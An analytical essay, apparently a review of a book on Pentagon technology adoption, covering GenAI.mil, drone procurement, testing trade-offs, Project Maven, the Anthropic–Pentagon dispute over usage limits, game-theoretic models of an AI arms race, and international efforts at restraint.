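The Pentagon has had an easier time adopting language models. In *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael* (2026), the Pentagon's chief technology officer told Congress that GenAI.mil, a secure service that gives staff access to commercial models, attracted 1.4 million users in five months. Michael said the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used it to write the operations order for an exercise in six weeks, with nine writers. Such orders used to take six to nine months. He did not say how good the order was. Users had entered 65 million prompts, or about two per person per week, so many of them were probably trying the service out. Even so, staff could now get a commercial product from the Pentagon itself, which Shah's squadron could not do when it needed moving maps.

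DIU's director told the same hearing about the Drone Dominance Program, a larger drone effort than Replicator. According to *Prepared Remarks by Owen West* (West, 2026), the program will spend $1.1 billion over 18 months. Companies compete in four rounds, and military operators test the drones and choose the winners. The Pentagon expects to buy more drones at a lower price each round.

West also reported that the Pentagon had made the Commercial Solutions Opening and other transaction agreements its default way to buy software. This comes close to meeting Shah's old test of success, which was whether the Pentagon absorbed DIUx's methods. But West called rapid contracting "insufficient" on its own. Products still stall while companies wait for permission to run them on military networks, access to classified facilities or a chance to test. He said the only transition that matters is the one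 that puts equipment in the hands of troops. Many of the prototypes DIU has counted as successes may not meet that standard.

Defence secretary Pete Hegseth wants to deal with the remaining delays by creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would buy drones and direct how the forces use them. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported his announcement in September. West took leave from DIU to lead the preparations, and in a memo of 30 November he and his deputy set a date of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. They plan to send President Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January. The command needs legislation, but they wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act in time (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

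The command could solve a problem that Kirchhoff described in 2024. He said the Navy knows how to buy another aircraft carrier, but an officer who wants 1,000 drones to experiment with may find that no office is responsible for buying them or has the money to do so. The command is still a plan with a deadline, and Replicator started the same way.

In July, GAO found that major weapons programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver, and it expected the figure to rise (Osmonbekov, 2026, *'If you don't act now, it will be existential'*). That average doesn't measure DIU's purchases, but it suggests that ten years of faster contracting for commercial products have done little for the Pentagon's biggest programmes.

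### Production and trade-offs

William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's chief buyer, doubted that commercial technology decided wars. In remarks that ChinaTalk's interviewer read to Kirchhoff, he said that quantum technology and AI were not the reason Ukraine was holding its own against Russia, and that what mattered was "hardcore production of really serious weaponry". He said that anyone who heard an exciting story about DIU should ask when the product would go into production, how many would be made, what it would cost and how it would work against China.

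Kirchhoff agreed that traditional weapons were still highly relevant. But on a visit to Ukraine he had been astonished by the digital systems its forces had built around artillery, tanks and trenches, and he expected new military strength to come from combining old weapons with digital systems. He describes the war fairly but doesn't answer LaPlante's questions about numbers and cost. The public still has only vague answers to those questions for Replicator.

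LaPlante also draws too sharp a contrast between new technology and production. Small drones matter in Ukraine largely because its forces use so many of them, as many as 10,000 a month by one estimate that the Congressional Research Service cites. Kirchhoff said in 2024 that Ukraine had pulled all 31 of its American Abrams tanks back from the front after Russian drones destroyed or disabled a quarter of them. LaPlante himself worked to speed up procurement, leading a Pentagon scheme that, according to Hicks and Sherman, brought selected weapons into service two to four years sooner. His questions are worth asking about any start-up's product, and West now holds DIU to much the same standard.

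Shah is frank that producing new weapons in quantity involves a trade-off, but he has not said whether he would cut troops, jets or carriers to pay for them. Kirchhoff was more specific, suggesting that the Pentagon might give up a future aircraft carrier and spend the money on experimental systems.

So far the Pentagon has largely avoided the choice. When Hicks needed money for Replicator, Representative Mike Gallagher warned her not to take it from anti-ship missiles, and she drew instead on accounts that were underspending. In 2025 Congress added $16 billion for drones, AI and other new technology, and the Pentagon's budget has since reached $1 trillion. The extra money has made Shah's recommendations easier to follow, but it has left the hardest one untested, because the Pentagon has not had to give up much to pay for the new systems.

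### Speed and testing

Faster buying can also leave less time to test whether a product works. In *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, Toh and Ayoub (2026) write that the Pentagon has sharply cut back its testing of major weapons and its work on preventing civilian harm while speeding up purchases. They add that many AI systems are proprietary, so the Pentagon may not have the data it needs to check them.

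Their examples include autonomous drones that American start-ups sent to Ukraine, which made errors, were hard to repair and failed against fairly basic jamming. They also describe the Army's contract with Microsoft, worth up to $22 billion, for augmented-reality headsets. Microsoft did not produce an effective prototype, and the Army has since moved the contract to Anduril. This illustrates a risk in Shah's advice to make a few large bets, since even a leading commercial company can fail at military work.

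Neither example shows that quick contracts caused the failure, and section 815 did not require the Pentagon to cut its testing. Shah would say that delay is also dangerous. He told Congress that the Pentagon had shifted the risk of innovation from officials in cubicles to the people doing the fighting, who must improvise with whatever equipment they have. That is a good argument against needless delay, but an untested weapon puts the same people at risk, along with any civilians nearby.

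The Pentagon has bought quickly and safely before. In the 2000s it rushed tens of thousands of mine-resistant trucks to Iraq and Afghanistan, testing them while factories were already building more. Hicks and Sherman report that casualties among troops in these trucks were about 75 percent lower than in Humvees. But the trucks used only proven technology, and the programme had an almost unlimited budget. Autonomous drones are much less mature. The operators who judge the Drone Dominance competitions can tell whether a drone is easy to use and hits its target, but recreating the jamming it would face near Taiwan is far harder.

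## The race with China and limits on military AI

People who worry about a race with China cite its progress to support three different demands: that the armed forces adopt existing tools faster, that companies build more powerful AI faster, and that the military accept fewer limits on how it uses AI. Someone can consistently accept one of these and reject the others. For example, DIUx built the refuelling app after the visit to Qatar without needing a breakthrough in AI or removing any safeguard.

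Shah argues mainly for faster adoption. Most of what he asked Congress for in 2020 would help the Pentagon use products that companies already make. He came closest to asking for more powerful AI when he complained that the Pentagon spent too little on AI research.

Shah has said much less about limits, and most of it comes from one television interview, PBS's *AI and Drone Warfare* (2024). The interviewer, Walter Isaacson, asked whether too much innovation could remove humans from the chain of decision. Shah answered that the Pentagon had been "pretty clear" that a human is always in the loop for a life-or-death decision. This overstated the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which was revised in 2023. It called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander could meet that standard without anyone approving each strike.

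Isaacson then asked whether war should become fully autonomous if a machine were ten times as accurate as a person. The transcript doesn't label the speakers, but the answer was probably Shah's, because Isaacson addressed the next question to Kirchhoff by name. He said that better accuracy and less collateral damage would be good, but that humans should still make the final decision. He added that adversaries "have a vote", since they may use the technology differently, and he left open how the United States should respond while keeping its values. This is the closest Shah comes to arguing that the race justifies fewer limits, but he doesn't actually make that argument.

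Shah does not appear to have taken a public position on an autonomous-weapons treaty, a pause in AI development, or the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The notice for his 2025 talk, Synapse's *Next-gen weapons, techno-battlefields, new rules of conflict*, lists AI "kill lists" among the subjects but does not indicate his opinion.

### Project Maven

Bob Work, the former deputy defence secretary whom Shah likes to quote, launched Project Maven in April 2017. American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Maven trained image-recognition software to pick out people, vehicles and other objects, so analysts could focus on the footage that mattered. Google supplied some of the technology under a subcontract.

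In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter saying the company "should not be in the business of war". Google said its work was for non-offensive purposes. The protesters replied that the military could use the same analysis to choose targets for drone strikes. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

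Shah attended some of Maven's meetings. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the engineers on the project, whom he described as Indian and Chinese immigrants, "loved it", and that the protesters were "a vocal minority" who had nothing to do with the work. He is right that they were a minority, since the signatories were roughly 4 percent of the about 85,000 employees at Google's parent company, but that doesn't show whether their argument was correct. The engineers he saw had also stayed on the project, and anyone who strongly objected had good reason not to be at the meetings.

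Bilal complains that *Unit X* never takes up that argument. The book calls the worried engineers "hopelessly naïve", which in his view "dodges the real debate about autonomous weapons" and about the part large technology companies play in war. The criticism is largely fair, because the book says far more about getting technology to the troops than about how they should control it. Still, Maven was not an autonomous weapon, because people decided what to do with its findings. It raised the harder problem of how carefully a tired analyst would check what the software had flagged.

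Google later reversed its position. In 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion. In February 2025 it dropped the pledge on weapons from its principles, and that December its Gemini model became the first available on GenAI.mil. Shah credits Russia's invasion of Ukraine with changing attitudes in Silicon Valley, whereas Google used the race to justify fewer limits. In explaining Google's decision in 2025, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika cited a global competition for leadership in AI and said that democracies should lead.

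### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was already working for the Pentagon when their dispute began. In January 2026 a Pentagon memo ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into all contracts for AI services within 180 days, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. Anthropic would not agree to two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It said AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the Pentagon had no interest in either use, but it would not let a supplier set the limits.

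The two sides also disagreed over a military operation. After American forces captured Venezuela's president in January, Anthropic asked the defence software company Palantir about the use of Anthropic's AI. Describing the episode on a podcast, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said officials were shocked to realise how much they relied on Anthropic (Fortune, 2026).

In February defence secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that if it refused the new terms, he could cancel its contract, declare it a supply-chain risk, or force it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. Hegseth chose the supply-chain label, a measure meant for foreign adversaries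 that the government had never applied to an American company. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations notes that he announced it on 27 February, hours before the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools. Soon afterwards, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon and said it had secured all the safety terms Anthropic wanted.

In February the Associated Press reported that Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who ran Maven during the Google protest, had called Anthropic's limits "reasonable" and said that large language models were "not ready for prime time" in national security work, least of all in fully autonomous weapons. He had more sympathy for Anthropic than he had felt for Google in 2018. That makes sense, because Google gave up the whole project, while Anthropic was willing to do nearly everything the Pentagon wanted.

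The courts have disagreed. Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two places. In March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily halted the designation. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it could simply stop using Claude, and she called its conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to *Pentagon AI architect on the future of warfare* (Albergotti, 2026). In August she struck down the designation under one of the laws. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that would have barred military contractors from doing business with it.

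On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority feared "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). It also thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the contract allowed. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed three major rulings since 2018 that had favoured the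 executive.

The majority's worry about suppliers is serious. Unlike a shell manufacturer, which has no say in where the army fires its shells, a company that updates and hosts an AI model can change what the model does after the sale. Kirchhoff described the same dependence in 2024 when he told PBS that Elon Musk, who controls the Starlink satellite network, was deciding by himself who would get service. Kirchhoff had recently finished a policy residency at Anthropic when he suggested to ChinaTalk that the government might "bolt onto itself" private AI companies, much as NASA hires private firms to launch its rockets.

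But the Pentagon should respond to this kind of dependence by finding backup suppliers or models it can run on its own machines. It doesn't need to punish a company that states its terms openly. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A start-up founder who reads that may decide military work is too risky, and the Pentagon would lose the suppliers Shah wants it to attract. Faster procurement wouldn't solve this problem, because the military adopted Claude quickly and the trouble came from terms that nobody had settled in advance.

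In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Rosen treats the quarrel as a sign that public rules are missing, which seems right. If Congress decided how far the military may use AI for surveillance or targeting, a company and a defence secretary would not have to settle it in a contract. The threat to compel Anthropic also narrows the contrast with China. In the PBS interview one of the two men, probably Shah, said Beijing's pressure on start-ups "is not how we do business in America". Anthropic was still free to refuse and sue, though its refusal has been expensive.

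### When racing pays

Whether a race forces a country to drop its limits depends on what each side would gain. Suppose the United States and China each choose between racing to field autonomous weapons and holding back. The scores below are invented and run from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) for the United States. China's scores are the same with the roles reversed.

| United States | China | If an advantage matters most | If an accident matters most |
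|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 2 |
| Holds back | Races | 1 | 1 |

If an advantage matters most, the United States does better by racing, whatever China does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if China races. The same is true for China, so both race and each gets 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back won't solve it, because each side gains by breaking it. Inspection can help if the two sides face the choice every year. A country that cheats then gains one point in the first year, but loses one every year once its rival finds out and starts racing too.

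If both sides fear an accident more than they want an advantage, each does best to hold back when the other does, and the only reason to race is suspicion that the other will. Let *p* be the chance that China holds back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) to the United States, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one half. Inspectors could therefore end the race without any punishment by making each side moderately confident that the other is holding back.

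Software is difficult to inspect. Outsiders can count missiles, but a drone that needs a human's approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and an update could remove that requirement overnight.

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who is now an executive at CNAS, doubts that "arms race" is the right term. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) he argued that an arms race means rivals raising military spending unusually fast in response to each other, and that AI was too small a part of defence budgets to qualify. He also said AI was more like electricity, a technology with many uses, than like a missile. But he thought the competition was dangerous, because each side might cut testing short to field a system first, or speed up operations until people could no longer follow them. Scharre (2018) had warned that if one country crossed the line into autonomous weapons, others might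 feel they had to follow "just to remain competitive".

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models a race between several teams to build more powerful AI. Each team picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's system works equals its safety level, and if the system fails, it causes a disaster for everyone. The model also gives teams a level of "enmity" from 0 to 1. At 0, a team is as happy with a rival's success as with its own, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as the disaster.

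When two teams know exactly how far apart they are, the leader can set its safety level as high as its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Above that level, the other team does better by taking less care and overtaking it. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Halving the enmity cuts that chance to 40 percent. With enmity still at 1, cutting the lead to 0.1 raises it to 90 percent.

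The model partly supports both hawks and doves. A comfortable American lead would make it easier for the United States to be cautious, which is a real argument for staying ahead. But the gap between American and Chinese AI systems has narrowed, and in the model hostility is extremely dangerous when the race is close. The danger can also grow as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities. Inspectors would therefore do more good by checking that each side is keeping to agreed limits than by revealing who is ahead. These arguments have little bearing on a refuelling app, because its failure would not be a disaster for everyone.

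The argument against restraint is that a country that holds back alone gets the worst result, as the bottom row of the table shows. Its weakness may also tempt a rival to attack, so restraint meant to prevent a war could help cause one. This argument is strong for some autonomous weapons. If Chinese drones can keep fighting when their radio links fail and American ones can't, the difference could matter a great deal near Taiwan. But the argument doesn't justify every use the Pentagon might want. One of Anthropic's two limits is on mass surveillance of Americans, and keeping that limit would not make China any more likely to invade Taiwan.

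Deterrence can also fail by accident. When the Council on Foreign Relations asked whether the military might end up with a way of fighting it could not control, Kirchhoff answered rather than Shah. He said that forces might gain decisive advantages from autonomous systems in places where communications fail, but would have to plan in advance how the machines should behave. He said it is sometimes "too easy to accidentally start a war" and mentioned the Gulf of Tonkin, where in 1964 American ships reported a North Vietnamese attack that almost certainly never happened, and Congress responded by authorising force.

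People at least had time to question the Tonkin reports, though they failed to do so properly. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, Scharre warned of "flash wars", named after the flash crashes in which trading programs make share prices plunge within minutes. A stock exchange can suspend trading during a crash, but there is no one to call a halt when two armies' machines are shooting at each other. A state could lose control this way even if every machine worked as designed, because neither side can test its machines against the other's secret software.

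### Attempts at restraint in 2026

After 13 years of discussion, a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat, in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), reported that experts have two years to write the text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

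Shah's argument bears directly on these talks because he wants the Pentagon to buy many more autonomous systems. His firm invests in companies that make them. Rules requiring a human decision before each lethal strike would be consistent with what he told PBS, but would also ban some of the drones best able to survive jamming. He has not said whether he would choose the rules or the drones.

The United States and China have one narrow bilateral understanding on military AI. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement set up no inspections and did not cover conventional weapons. It was a sensible place to start, since both countries have little to gain and a great deal to lose from letting a machine launch a nuclear missile. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85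 countries present endorsed a broader declaration, but the United States and China did not.

Other proposals would slow the building of more powerful AI. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools could give rivals the confidence that the payoff table shows they need. In September Amodei also called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause. According to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President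 Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the leading companies.

Shah's case for faster adoption is compatible with these proposals. The Pentagon could take years to make good use of the models it already has, so it could follow nearly all his advice while companies slowed their development of new ones. If both the United States and China slowed down, adoption would matter even more, because neither could count on a better model to make up for using the current one badly. Shah would find it harder to accept a slowdown that China ignored, because Chinese developers could use the delay to catch up.
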